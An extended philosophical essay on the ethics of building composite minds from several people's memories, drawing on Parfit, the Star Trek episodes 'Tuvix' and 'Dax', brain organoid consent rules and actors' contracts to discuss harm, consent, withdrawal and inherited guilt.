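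Schwitzgebel and Garza say that a maker who can choose a being's features should not choose ones that "doom it to pointless misery". Some misery does serve a purpose. Ann may be gentle with frightened patients because she remembers being frightened herself, and a composite with her gentleness but no memory of fear might find its own behaviour hard to understand. So the engineer has to ask what purpose each painful memory would serve in the mind that receives it. Often he could keep the scene and soften the feeling, if the two can be separated in human memories as the mouse experiments suggest.

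There is a reason to leave a copy's pain alone. If Ann is dying and hopes the copy will carry on her life, she may not want it to stop grieving for her sister, and the copy, having Ann's values, would probably agree. That reason would not justify leaving a composite with Ben's nightmares.

### "You wouldn't have existed otherwise"

The engineer may give the same answer to all these complaints. Without the hospital's order, or without Ben's memories, he would have made a different mind or none at all. The composite is on the whole glad to be alive. So what he did hasn't made it worse off, and it has nothing to complain about.

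This is a version of what Parfit called the non-identity problem. In one of his examples, a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a child and gives it a bad start in life. If she had waited, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child, and the one she had would never have existed. That child's life is worth living despite the bad start, so it is hard to say whom she harmed, even though it seems natural to say that she should have waited for the child's sake.

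The problem arises only if the wrong and the victim's existence can't be separated, and for a composite they often can be.

| The complaint | What the engineer could have done instead | Would the same composite have existed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He hid the truth | Told it on the first morning | Yes |
| He used its memories to keep it working | Let it leave | Yes |
| He gave it Ben's terror along with the barn | Copied the scene and softened the feeling | Probably |
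| He chose three unhappy donors | Chose three happier ones | Probably not |

The reply therefore fails against the complaints about deception and control, at least once the composite is awake. Schwitzgebel and Garza discuss a couple who have a child, give him eight happy years, and kill him painlessly on his ninth birthday so that they can afford a boat. The parents argue that they would never have had him if they had expected to pay for him until he was eighteen. This is no excuse, because deciding to have a child made them responsible for him, and they can't later take back the life they gave him. Likewise, the hospital can't excuse itself by saying that it would never have paid for a nurse who was free to leave.

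The complaint about Ben's terror depends on how much the engineer could have changed and still made the same composite. Softening one feeling in one memory surely leaves the same mind in better condition. If the composite's identity depended on every detail of its contents, any change would have produced someone else. An engineer could then add a lifelong toothache to the design and tell the composite that a mind without it would have been someone else, which can't be right.

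The remaining issue is the choice of donors, where the engineer's reply is strongest. Parfit's answer was that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. If the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the one where people are worse off is worse, even if they are different people. This explains why the engineer should have chosen happier donors, but it doesn't give the composite grounds for complaint.

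James Woodward argued in *The Non-Identity Problem* (1986) that an act can wrong someone even if it leaves them better off overall. He imagines an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and everyone on board dies, so the refusal saved his life, but the airline still violated his rights. A composite's maker might likewise have violated its rights, even though it is better off overall. The argument is strongest when we can name the right that was violated. A right not to be made in order to serve someone else is fairly plausible, but a right to have had happy donors is not.

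Seana Shiffrin argued in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999) that a benefit doesn't always excuse a harm. In her example, a rich man who can't reach his neighbours on their island drops gold bars to them from a plane, and one bar breaks a man's arm. The injured man is glad to have the gold, which is worth far more to him than an unbroken arm. But he never agreed to the risk and didn't need rescuing, so the rich man owes him an apology and probably the medical bill. Similarly, a composite can be glad to exist and still resent the nightmares that come with its borrowed memories. The difficulty is that Shiffrin's argument also applies to ordinary parents, since every child will suffer something it never agreed to. She accepts much of this, and concludes that having children is morally more complicated than people suppose.

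The problem may not arise for a copy. If Ann has died and the copy counts as Ann, then an engineer who leaves out her love for her nephew has damaged someone who existed before he began, much as a careless surgeon would.

### Tuvix

In "Tuvix", a 1996 episode of the television series *Star Trek: Voyager*, a composite's life conflicts directly with the lives of the people it came from. Tuvok, a severe and logical Vulcan officer, and Neelix, the ship's talkative cook, have been gathering orchids on a planet. The orchids reproduce by merging with other species. When a transporter, which takes things apart and reassembles them elsewhere, brings the men back, the orchids cause them to merge into one man, who calls himself Tuvix.

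Tuvix is a healthy merger of Tuvok and Neelix, with both men's memories and skills. DeCandido (2020), in *Star Trek: Voyager Rewatch*, notes that he cooks better than Neelix and that he follows a hunch to fix a fault Tuvok had expected to spend weeks on. The crew gets used to him, except for Kes, who was Neelix's girlfriend and Tuvok's pupil and has lost them both. After two weeks the ship's doctor, a computer program, finds a way to separate him. According to TrekCore's *Tuvix Synopsis*, Tuvix refuses, saying that he has a right to survive and that restoring the two men would amount to executing him. The doctor won't operate on an unwilling patient, so Captain Janeway does it herself. The episode ends after Tuvok and Neelix return.

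Janeway has a serious case for separating Tuvix. Two members of her crew vanished in an accident, and she can bring them back. They never agreed to give up their lives so that someone else could live, and they can't ask her for help. An anniversary article in Inverse calls her the only voice of reason in the episode and questions the assumption that the two men's suppressed personalities are content to live together. If Tuvok and Neelix still existed within Tuvix as separate subjects, separating them would rescue them, and Tuvix's refusal would carry much less weight. But the episode presents him as one man with one point of view.

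She also tells Tuvix that Tuvok would have given his own life to save two others. According to TV Tropes, Tuvix agrees that either man would have sacrificed himself, but says he has as much right to live as anyone. His answer seems right. A willingness to die for others is admirable because it is voluntary, and Tuvok's willingness can't serve as Tuvix's consent. In an early version of the script, Tuvix volunteered, which would have removed most of the problem.

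"The needs of the many outweigh the needs of the few" is a famous line from the *Star Trek* films, though Gizmodo finds it an odd principle for a crew that is more like a family. The principle would also allow a surgeon to kill a healthy visitor and use his organs to save two patients, which hardly anyone accepts. But we do let people accept a loss at one time in their lives for a larger gain at another, as when someone has a painful operation. One of the opening questions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) is why so many of us think such trade-offs are fine within one life but wrong between different lives.

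So it matters who Tuvix is. On Lewis's view, Tuvok and Neelix both survive as Tuvix, who isn't a third person. Separating him would then be something like operating on two men who temporarily share a body and don't want the operation. On Parfit's view, he is neither of them, and Janeway is ending one life to restore two. But Parfit would also ask what becomes of Tuvix afterwards. If Tuvok and Neelix remember their weeks as Tuvix and keep some of his attachments, he has divided rather than simply died, though each man lacks much of what made him Tuvix. DeCandido complains that the writers never show how the two men feel about what happened, which we would need to know to answer Parfit's question.

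DeCandido calls the forced procedure despicable on its face, but adds that captains sometimes have to order subordinates to their deaths. The comparison is weak because an officer whom Janeway sends into a burning engine room may die, but she doesn't need him to, while her plan for Tuvix works only if he ceases to exist. A reviewer for TrekToday makes a better point about procedure, which is that there was no hearing, although Tuvix had both men's memories and could presumably have said whether they would have wanted to stay joined. He would have been a biased witness, since his life was at stake, but an independent judge could have allowed for that.

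On balance, Janeway seems to have wronged Tuvix. For two weeks she gave him duties and treated him as a person, and he had plans and friends by the time she had him separated against his will. If the crew had kept him unconscious from his arrival, as one of DeCandido's readers suggests, there would have been little to object to, because nobody would yet have had a future to lose. Anyone who thinks Tuvok and Neelix were alive throughout, but unable to act, will reasonably disagree.

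The conflict in "Tuvix" arises because the same matter can't be Tuvix and also be Tuvok and Neelix. Copying a living person creates no such conflict. If the engineer scans Ann without harming her, she is still there when the copy wakes up, so nobody has to end the copy to get her back. She and the copy may both claim the house, but both can live. If the scan kills Ann, ending the copy won't revive her. Nor would anyone have to end a patchwork or a merger to get back donors who survived the recording.

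Another of DeCandido's readers points out that transporters in *Star Trek* have sometimes duplicated people, so the ship could perhaps have had all three men. An engineer who works with recordings could manage this more easily. If he merges Ann and Ben but keeps a complete file of each, he can later run both files and leave the composite running. He would face Janeway's choice only if he had deleted the files, or if his only machine was already running someone.

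## Whose consent would be needed?

Nobody asked Tuvok or Neelix whether they were willing to become Tuvix. An engineer who builds a composite on purpose can ask first, but it isn't obvious whose consent is needed or what those people would be agreeing to.

Copying Ann mainly requires Ann's agreement, and she has a fair idea of what she is agreeing to because the copy will be like her. Combining her with Ben and Cleo requires all three to agree, and none of them can know what the result will be like. Sotala and Valpola warn that two minds may wrongly believe their preferences are compatible, and that even compatible preferences may interact to produce new ones that nobody could have foreseen. In their example, two minds that both want to promote communism merge, study it further, and find that one favours Leninism and the other Maoism.

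The engineer can't solve this just by telling the donors more. To tell Ann what her memories would be mixed with, he would have to tell her about the barn, which Ben has kept secret for thirty years. He could limit himself to saying that one donor committed a crime as a child, but she might reasonably want to know which crime. A copy of Ann alone raises no such conflict, because she already knows what goes into it.

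A donor can consent to a risk, as patients in drug trials do. Their consent counts even though nobody knows whether the drug works, provided the doctors have told them what is known. By that standard, the engineer should tell each donor which memories he will take, roughly what sort of people the other donors are, what the composite mind is for, and whether it will know where its memories came from.

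Agreeing to be copied is separate from agreeing to be mixed with other people, and someone could consent to either without the other. If Ann pays for a copy so that someone with her whole character can look after her nephew, mixing in Ben defeats her purpose. Cleo might happily give her ear for music to a composite but hate the thought of a full copy of herself.

### Rules written for copies

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm use the term "digital duplicate" for a partial imitation of a real person that can act to some extent on its own, such as a chatbot that writes like a particular professor. They propose that making and using one is permissible if the person has given informed consent, the duplicate does at least a little good, people who deal with it know what it is, somebody has taken suitable steps against harm, and it doesn't stand in where the real person ought to be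 present. A husband who sends a chatbot duplicate of himself to hear about his wife's day breaks the last condition. Danaher and Nyholm claim only that these conditions are jointly sufficient, not that each is always necessary, and they don't claim that a permissible duplicate is a good idea.

The proposal excludes artificial beings that don't imitate anyone in particular, even when the makers used data from many people, so it doesn't cover an average of many brains. A patchwork is a borderline case, because it recreates parts of particular people but nobody means it to pass for any of them.

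Two of the conditions apply quite well to composites. One is that the composite and its friends should know what it is. The other is that if Ann's nephew needs his aunt, the engineer shouldn't send him a mind with a third of her memories instead.

The consent condition is more difficult. Danaher and Nyholm want the person being duplicated to be able to try out the duplicate, and veto it, before anyone else uses it. A veto does no harm to a chatbot, but a composite may be a person by the time Ann can talk to it, and her veto would then end its life. The same is true of a conscious copy of Ann, though she has less need to try it out because she can predict most of what it will be like.

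Other conditions are too weak for a being that can suffer. Danaher and Nyholm would accept a duplicate that merely amuses its owner at night, but amusement is hardly enough reason to create someone who has Ben's nightmares. They also worry that a digital file is easy to copy and share, and wonder whether a kill switch would help. If the composite is a person, a kill switch would be a means of killing someone. Their conditions protect the donor and the public but not the duplicate, which is reasonable for the chatbots they have in mind.

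*Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more flexible framework based on harm and proportionality. The weight of values such as transparency and "information permission" varies between medicine, education, memorials and entertainment. The framework could also count harm to a composite. But the paper recommends treating duplicates as tools for particular contexts, and a composite that is a person isn't a tool.

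### Three people, three vetoes

Ben can surely refuse to hand over his own memories, but that doesn't mean he can stop the engineer from combining Ann's with Cleo's. The engineer would have to ask the two women again, though, because each agreed to be a third of one mind and would now be half of another. A donor may also object to being combined with a particular person. If Ben once attacked Ann, she might be willing to join any composite except one that includes his memories.

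Three donors form three pairs who might object to each other, while a hundred form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950. Even if no donor objects to another, unanimity soon becomes unlikely as donors are added. If each donor independently has a 90% chance of approving a proposed mixture, the chance that all of them approve is 0.9³, or about 73%, for three donors, about 35% for ten, and about one in 38,000 for a hundred.

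Anyone who wants to build a large composite will be tempted to ask for open-ended consent, in which donors agree in advance to have their memories combined with those of whoever else signs up. Medical researchers already ask for similar consent from people who donate cells.

### Five donors in one dish

A brain organoid is a small piece of tissue that scientists grow from stem cells to model part of the brain. In *Brain Chimeroids reveal individual susceptibility to neurotoxic triggers*, Antón-Bolaños, Faravelli and colleagues (2024) made organoids that each combined cells from several people. According to The Transmitter's *Brain 'chimeroids' reveal person-to-person differences rooted in genetics*, one donor's cells usually outgrew the rest when the team mixed the stem cells at the start. So the team grew each donor's cells separately until they were multiplying more slowly, then broke up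 these organoids and mixed the pieces. The resulting organoids had balanced numbers of cells from up to five people. When the team exposed them to alcohol or an epilepsy drug, the cells responded differently depending on the donor. One scientist hopes to include cells from tens or hundreds of donors.

Chimeroids, which are brain organoids grown from several donors' cells, are the closest thing to a composite mind that anyone has made from human brain tissue, and their donors have had to give some form of consent. They contain nobody's memories, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (2026) concludes that present models lack the biological complexity that might indicate a capacity for sentience.

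Cell donors usually give broad consent, agreeing once to research in general. According to *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research*, biobanks have little choice, because the projects that will use the cells may not exist yet. The article also notes that Britain's Human Tissue Act exempts cultured and banked stem cell lines from its normal consent rules, so hardly any regulation applies to making organoids from them. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommends that consent forms mention neural organoids wherever researchers can realistically foresee such a use. *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications* goes further, regarding broad consent as generally unsuitable for uses that some donors may object to. For now, it favors asking donors about each project.

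Compromises include tiered consent, in which a donor chooses among kinds of use, and dynamic consent, in which researchers keep in touch and she can update her choices. The Nuffield working group found mixed evidence about whether people want these options. In a British exercise in 2017, some participants thought such limits could put them off taking part, while most participants in a European one wanted some restrictions on broad consent. In The Scientist's *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics*, the legal scholar Nita Farahany argues for continuing oversight instead of broad consent, perhaps with panels of patients' families and advocacy groups.

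Broad consent is tolerable for cells largely because most donors lose little whichever project uses them. Even so, some people in an American study cited by the Nuffield working group saw organoids as an extension of the donor. *Organoids*, a systematic review of the ethical literature, reports that donors are wary of uses such as cloning and human enhancement. If people feel this way about a small piece of tissue that holds no memories, an engineer can't assume they would give broad consent for the use of a deathbed memory.

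Tiered consent would suit composites better. Ann could offer her skill with frightened patients but not her memory of the deathbed, or agree to help make a nurse but not a character in a game. If the engineer later wanted to add a fourth donor before switching the composite on, he would have to ask the first three again.

Once the composite is a person, the decision to take in a fourth donor's memories is mainly its own. Ann has no right to forbid it, just as a mother has no right to choose her grown daughter's books. But copying Ann's memories from the composite into another mind is a new use, so it needs her agreement as well as the composite's. Sotala and Valpola imagine minds passing memories around so freely, "by trade or theft", that they all end up knowing almost everything. Even then, Ann's agreement would be needed each time her memories were copied into a new mind.

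### Faces that belong to nobody

Film producers can already mix people's features until nobody is recognisable, and American actors have negotiated rules about it. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin from the actors' union, defines a digital replica as a digital copy of a performer's voice or likeness. Under the 2023 film and television contract, a producer generally needs the performer's consent to make and use one.

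That contract has different rules for a "synthetic performer", a digital figure that gives the impression of being a real actor but isn't recognisable as any identifiable one. The producer has to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain, but usually has no individual to ask. The one exception concerns patchworks of real actors' features. If a producer puts an actor's name and one of her main facial features into the instructions for an AI system, and the figure comes out with, say, recognisably her eyes, she has to consent. A producer who gets the same eyes without naming her apparently doesn't need her consent.

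Screen Daily reports that 91.4% of the SAG-AFTRA members who voted approved a successor contract in 2026. In the contract, producers declare that they don't intend to use synthetic performers in human roles unless this would bring "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* adds that the parties didn't define that phrase, but a producer has to show that the synthetic performer is worth more than both a union member in person and a digital replica of that member. If they can't agree, the union can ask an arbitrator for damages, which may exceed what a human would have earned.

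The rules for advertisements set different payments for replicas and synthetic performers. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), an actor whose replica appears in a commercial earns what she would have earned in person. If a synthetic performer appears beside at least one human principal, the producer owes one and a half session fees plus pension and health contributions. This charge is based on what a human performer would have received, not on whose faces the AI system learned from. A New York law signed in December 2025 also requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers they knowingly use, with a penalty of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law also defines synthetic performers by whether anyone could recognise a real performer in them.

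These rules replace individual consent with collective bargaining and disclosure once nobody is recognisable. This is practical, protects actors' jobs and keeps audiences from being fooled. But the rules don't settle whether the people whose material was combined have lost their claim or just can't prove it.

### Wine and grain

Roman lawyers faced a similar question about property. If two men's wine ran together, even by accident, both owned the mixture. If their grain got mixed without their agreement, each still owned his own grains, however hard they were to pick out. A mind that is a patchwork of memories is like the grain, because each memory still comes from one donor, while a mind that averages memories is like the wine. In both cases, Roman law let the owners keep their claims even when they could no longer identify what was theirs.

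Donors can't own shares in a person, but the engineer might owe them money, an apology or a promise to stop. The Romans were still right to separate what someone can identify from what they are owed.

Some of a donor's claims depend on whether anyone could recognize the memory as his. If nobody, including the composite, could ever connect the burning barn with Ben, the memory can't expose him and nobody can use it to impersonate him. But he can still object that the engineer copied it from his brain without asking, just as a man who secretly reads a stranger's diary wrongs her even if he never repeats a word.

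Research on human tissue often treats these complaints as one. *Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders* gives the conventional guideline for reusing tissue as "consent or anonymization", which makes removing the donor's name a substitute for asking. It also notes that researchers can't return a medical finding to a donor they can't identify. Anonymity would be a greater problem for a composite, because the engineer couldn't tell it whose kitchens it remembers, and it needs to know that to correct its story about itself.

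The size of a contribution is a poor guide to whether it needs consent. Ben's memory of the barn may be one among a hundred, but he would sooner give up the other ninety-nine. If a thousand brains are averaged, probably nothing is left of it that anyone could call a memory. The engineer still needs consent for the recording, whatever trace it leaves in the result. Otherwise the engineer could scan a thousand people against their will without wronging any of them, which can't be right.

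This argument applies less clearly to language models, which learn from text. People who publish their writing have already let strangers learn from it. Whether a company may train a model on it is a separate dispute.

### What the dead agreed to

Suppose Cleo has died and left a recording of her brain but no instructions. Danaher and Nyholm think one should normally get a person's consent before they die. Failing that, they suggest waiting until the dead person's interest in the matter has faded, perhaps about seventy years, as with copyright in many countries. Waiting that long would also suit composites, because most of the people Cleo remembers would be dead by then too.

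The engineer may not want to wait, and might ask Cleo's husband instead. Actors' contracts allow a similar step, in which a producer who wants a replica of a dead performer asks her legal representative for consent. But a representative who can protect Cleo's career isn't necessarily the right person to give away her memory of the evening she met her husband. He appears in that memory, and he may want her back so badly that he would agree to almost anything.

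A dead person's past generosity would be some evidence of what she would have agreed to. If she taught for thirty years and gave her students everything she knew, she would probably have let a composite have her ear for music, but her teaching doesn't suggest that she would have shared her memories of her marriage. In *Zendegi*, Nasim's brain model is based on dead organ donors, few of whom can have expected to help populate a computer game. English law presumes that most adults agree to donate organs such as kidneys unless they have opted out, but even that presumption doesn't cover rare transplants such as a face, which seem a closer comparison for private memories.

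Even if Cleo left written permission for a copy, the engineer shouldn't mix her memories with Ann's and Ben's. She may have wanted to live on, and she wouldn't live on in a composite.

### The sister, the patients and the brother

Ann's memory of the deathbed is also a record of her sister's last hours, and thousands of her other memories include people who never agreed to their use. Sotala and Valpola point out that someone who didn't mind losing his own privacy might still refuse to merge, because other people have trusted him with their secrets.

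As a nurse, Ann has a professional duty to keep her patients' secrets, and she has no right to let the engineer pass them on. A copy of her would know these secrets, but it would also have her discretion and her reasons for it. A composite might get the secrets from Ann but its discretion from Ben, who has kept one secret of his own well but has never had to keep a patient's.

Giving everyone who appears in a memory a veto would go too far. People write memoirs, and Ann may describe her sister's death to a friend without asking her nephew. But a memory contains far more than a description. The composite would seem to remember the sister's face and voice from beside the bed, including things Ann would never have mentioned. A sensible rule might let Ann share what she could decently have told a stranger, and require the other people's agreement for anything more intimate. Cleo's husband would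 then have a say about their wedding night but not about a concert they both attended.

The engineer could avoid most of the problem by leaving out the episodes and transferring only the skill Ann gained from them.

Other people don't always benefit from secrecy. Ben's brother took the blame for the fire when Ben was twelve, and he might be delighted if a composite told everyone that Ben lit it. The neighbour might want to know too. Ben could reasonably reply that the confession should come from him. But if he refuses to let the engineer have the memory, he is still protecting himself at his brother's expense.

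### Taking it back

In 2001, before Natallie Evans had her ovaries removed because of cancer, she and her partner, Howard Johnston, had a British clinic create six embryos from her eggs and his sperm. After they separated, he withdrew his consent to using the embryos. British law let either of them withdraw consent until the clinic had placed an embryo in her body. Evans argued that the embryos were her only chance of having a child genetically related to her, but the European Court of Human Rights upheld the law in 2007.

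That was a hard result for her, but the rule is a useful model because it gives each contributor a veto up to a fixed moment and none after it. For a composite, the natural moment is when it first becomes able to have experiences. If Ben withdraws before then, Ann and Cleo lose a project they cared about, but if he withdraws later, the engineer would have to alter somebody's mind to remove his contribution.

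*Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* recommends that cell donors always be able to withdraw as new uses arise. A laboratory can respect that by discarding the donor's tissue, as long as it feels nothing. If a composite model feels nothing, an engineer could likewise switch it off and rebuild it without the donor, since he probably couldn't remove her contribution from the finished model. But if the composite is a person, its refusal to be switched off should normally prevail over the donor's wish to withdraw, just as a kidney donor can't ask for the kidney back.

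If the engineer stole the recording and Ben never consented, Ben has a much stronger complaint, but it is against the engineer. A man could sue a fertility clinic that used his sperm without permission, but nobody would think of ending the resulting child's life as a remedy.

Ann can still withdraw much of her consent after the composite wakes. She can have the engineer delete her original recording, forbid him to use it in other minds, and stop him from using her name to advertise the composite. A backup of the composite is a harder case because it also contains her memories. The composite should be able to keep a backup to recover from an accident, but not to start a second composite without asking her.

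The composite itself may want to lose a memory, such as Ben's memory of the fire. It can then consent to the operation as any patient would, and Ben has no right to insist that it keep the memory.

### Merging by force

All this assumes that the donors go on living their own lives, but a merger may end their separate existence. Sotala and Valpola ask, without answering, whether forcing a merger on a mind would be equivalent to murder and when a mind may consent to one.

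How serious a crime it is to force someone into a merger depends on whether the victim survives. If the engineer forces Ann to merge with Ben, he has killed her on theories that rule out surviving a merger, but not on Lewis's view. A court would probably have to rule before philosophers agreed, and it could treat forced merger as a separate crime. The crime could be considered at least as serious as brain surgery on someone who has refused it, and as serious as murder when little of the victim's character and plans survives.

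The composite might tell the court that it is glad to exist and doesn't resent the engineer. That shouldn't count as consent, because the composite no longer has quite the attitudes Ann had when she refused, and it was the engineer who changed them.

Voluntary mergers are harder to judge. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some choices change what a person cares about so deeply that she can't know in advance what it will be like to have made them. Her examples include becoming a vampire and having a first child. People do consent to having children, so not knowing what a merger will be like can't by itself make consent impossible. But a new mother who regrets her decision can still complain and get help, while a person who merges with others may no longer exist to regret it.

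Honesty is also a problem. Sotala and Valpola observe that each side must believe the other is truthful about its preferences and not mistaken about them. They add that in a world of digital minds, someone might build a flawed mind to sabotage those it joined. If Ben hides the fire from Ann and she would have refused to merge with an arsonist, he has obtained her agreement by deceit, and the composite then remembers both deceiving Ann and being deceived by Ben.

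Ann's agreement also wouldn't mean much if she had no real alternative. If no hospital will hire a nurse who hasn't merged, her signature is weak evidence that she chose freely. Sotala and Valpola ask whether the law should restrict merging if merged minds do much better in the job market, so that nobody feels forced to join in. They doubt that a ban would work if the advantages were large and the police couldn't easily detect mergers. Countries that allow assisted dying commonly require repeated requests and checks for outside pressure, and those precautions would make sense here even if merging isn't dying.

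Merging in stages would help. The engineer could link Ann and Ben for an hour, disconnect them, and ask each alone whether to continue. He has to ask while they are apart, because while they are linked it may be unclear whether one person is answering or two. Sotala and Valpola leave open whether there is a point after which two merged minds can't separate without serious damage. If there is, the engineer must get their final answers before they reach it.

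They also suggest that someone who wants to preserve her identity could let a copy merge in her place. They add that the copy might well refuse, since it would have the same instinct for self-preservation, though it might mind less if it only wanted at least one version of her to survive. If the copy is awake, Ann can't consent on its behalf. It remembers signing the form, but it also remembers expecting to be the one who went home, so the engineer has to ask the copy too. If he merges a recording that has never been switched on, there is no copy to ask, and Ann's permission is enough for her share.

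## Would a composite inherit its donors' promises, guilt and relationships?

A composite of Ann, Ben and Cleo might wake up believing that it owes money, is a criminal and is married. Suppose Ann borrowed $20,000 from a friend shortly before the engineer recorded her, Ben burned down the barn, and Cleo has since died, leaving a husband. The composite would remember spending the money, striking the match and coming home to the husband.

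The debt is the easiest case. If Ann is alive, she still owes the $20,000, and her friend has no reason to ask a composite or a copy for it. If Ann is dead, the friend can claim the money from her estate. A copy that counted as Ann and took over her house and savings would also have to take over the debt. The composite has no claim to the house, so it doesn't owe the debt.

Guilt works differently from debt, because anyone can pay what Ann owes but only Ben can serve his sentence. Cleo's marriage depends on her husband, who isn't a donor and would still have to want to live with the composite or a copy, however much of Cleo went into it.

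### A tenth of an arsonist

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, argued that what a convict deserves depends on how closely he is still connected to who he was when he committed the crime. He deserves less punishment if the connections are weak, and may deserve none if they are very weak. Parfit compares the convict's later self to a sane accomplice, whose guilt depends on how far he was involved. In a later example, a ninety-year-old man who deservedly won the Nobel Peace Prize confesses that at twenty he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl. Parfit thinks the man may no longer deserve punishment, and that this is one reason many countries set a time limit on prosecutions.

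By that standard, Ben himself may deserve very little for a fire he lit at twelve. Suppose instead that he lit it at forty, a week before the recording, and deserves ten years in prison. Parfit gives no formula for how much a composite with a tenth of his memories would deserve, but the simplest one would be a tenth of the sentence, or one year. Ben would still deserve all ten, so if the engineer made ten such composites, the fire would lead to twenty years in prison altogether. If he made a hundred full copies of Ben instead, the total would be 1,010 years.

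Parfit could reply that accomplices don't divide a fixed sentence between them either, since ten people who rob a bank together deserve more punishment in total than one person who robs it alone. But each of the ten took part in the robbery, and the man of ninety did hit the policeman, while the composite didn't exist when the barn burned. Weak connections may reduce the guilt of someone who committed a crime, but it doesn't follow that strong ones can make someone guilty of a crime they didn't commit.

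On the opposing view, only the person who committed a crime can deserve punishment for it. Parfit illustrates this with an imagined case in which his brain is divided and two people wake up, Lefty and Righty. Suppose Parfit committed crimes before the division and survives it as Righty. Lefty has the same character and apparent memories, but he didn't exist when Parfit committed the crimes. If they were the work of a homicidal maniac, Lefty would be one too, and the police might have to lock him up to protect people, but they couldn't say he deserved it.

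Parfit considers this view defensible if identity is a deep fact beyond the mental connections. He doesn't believe there is such a fact, and he thinks that without one, it is defensible either to conclude that nobody ever deserves punishment or to deny it.

An equal-shares composite isn't Ben, so on the opposing view it bears none of his guilt. A copy made while Ben is alive bears none either. A copy made after his death is guilty only if it counts as Ben.

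Suppose the composite has the memory of the fire without the spite that made Ben light it, so it is horrified to remember striking the match. Locke tied punishment to what a person can remember doing, so he would apparently have to blame this composite. Parfit thinks that forgetting a crime isn't enough to remove guilt and that changes of character matter more, so he could excuse it almost entirely. But imagine another composite that has all of Ben's spite and has never heard of the fire. If character counts for more than memory, this one deserves more punishment than the one that remembers, which can't be right. A court might have reason to keep it from starting fires, but not to punish it for the barn fire.

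Requiring identity gives the better answer in both cases, though a guilty person could exploit it. If Ben merged with two innocent people, the police would have nobody to arrest. In *Criminal Law and Multiple Personality Disorder*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke make a similar objection to excusing people whose personality has changed, since a criminal could plan the change in advance. They add that courts need a yes-or-no test because they can't declare anyone partly guilty, though they can shorten a sentence.

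Merging would be a bad way for Ben to escape arrest. If he kept nearly all of himself, he would still be Ben, and the police could arrest him. To stop being Ben, he would have to lose so much of himself that it would be about as bad for him as dying.

A composite that isn't guilty may still have a duty because of what it knows. In the original story, where Ben's brother took the blame, the composite is like a witness. It should probably give Ben the chance to confess first, and if he won't, it has good reason to tell the brother. It can't apologise for the fire, because only Ben can do that.

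### The hearing in "Dax"

In "Dax", a 1993 episode of *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine*, a court considers a similar question. Jadzia Dax is a Trill, a species in which some people live joined to a symbiont, a long-lived creature that carries the memories of its earlier hosts. An envoy named Tandro wants to extradite Jadzia for treason and for the murder of his father, a general. The alleged crimes took place thirty years earlier, when the symbiont's host was a diplomat called Curzon, and both carry the death penalty.

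Hemenover's *Episode Synopsis* sets out the arguments. Sisko, the space station's commander, claims that the person who allegedly committed the crime no longer exists. A Trill witness testifies that joining blends the personalities of host and symbiont, and that hosts are adults when joined. But he agrees with Tandro that a new host would remember an earlier host's crime and feel guilty about it. Tandro points out that on Sisko's view, a guilty Trill could escape punishment by avoiding capture until the symbiont changed hosts. The station's doctor says that Jadzia's brainwaves are unlike Curzon's, but has to admit that the symbiont's haven't changed.

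Sisko finally argues that Jadzia was already a person before she was joined, since she had earned several degrees by then. Tandro asks whether she accepted responsibility for criminal acts when she chose to be joined. Before she can answer, the general's widow comes in and says that Curzon was in bed with her when the traitor sent his message to the enemy.

That clears Curzon and ends the hearing, so the arbiter never has to decide whether Jadzia would have had to answer for his crimes if he had been guilty. The Federalist (2018) concludes that neither side fully refutes the other's arguments, which seems fair.

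Tandro's last question is his best, but it wouldn't work against a composite, which never agreed to anything. Jadzia competed for years to be joined and knew what it involved. Her symbiont was also there thirty years ago, while no part of the composite was ever near the barn. A court could therefore convict Jadzia and acquit the composite without contradicting itself.

### Robin and Jennifer

Courts have had to decide who is responsible when someone with dissociative identity disorder commits a crime. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke find three tests in American rulings. Robin Grimsley, charged with drunken driving in Ohio, said that another personality, Jennifer, had been in control without her knowledge. In 1982 the court held Grimsley responsible because only one person was driving the car, and whichever personality was in control had acted consciously and voluntarily.

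A federal appeals court took another approach in 1993, in the case of a woman who had taken a newborn from a hospital. It said the trial court should have considered whether her main personality knew what was happening. In a 1984 Hawaii case, the court wanted every personality examined but didn't explain what to do if some were innocent. The legal scholar Elyn Saks would acquit unless every personality either took part in the crime or could have prevented it and didn't.

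Saks argues that the personalities may be separate persons, partly because some of them meet Dennett's conditions for being a person. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke reply that those conditions distinguish a person from a plant, but not one person from another. Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens both meet them, for example, but are the same man. They think that sharing a body, a brain and memories that come from the same experiences is enough to make the personalities parts of one person.

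Defendants rarely succeed with dissociative identity disorder as a defence. MDedge's *Dissociative identity disorder* lists rulings from 1998 and 2000 in which courts refused to admit evidence of the disorder because they doubted the science was reliable.

None of this helps much with Ben's fire, because in all these cases the body on trial had committed the crime. It would matter if a merger burned down another barn. If the merger is one subject, it is as guilty as anyone else would be. If Ann, Ben and Cleo are still separate subjects inside it and only Ben was involved, the merger would be guilty under the Ohio court's test but not under Saks's. Saks is right that prison would punish two innocent people, but an acquittal would leave Ben free to do it again. The court might have to restrain all three for other people's safety, without claiming that Ann or Cleo deserved it.

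### Keeping someone else's word

Ann promised her dying sister that she would look after her nephew. Parfit suggests that a promise, like guilt, may bind someone less as their connections to the person who made it weaken. He thinks Ann couldn't prevent this by promising on behalf of all her later selves, because she can plausibly commit only her present self, just as she can't commit her neighbour. So she couldn't have bound the composite. A copy that counts as Ann and has her whole character would be bound about as firmly as she was.

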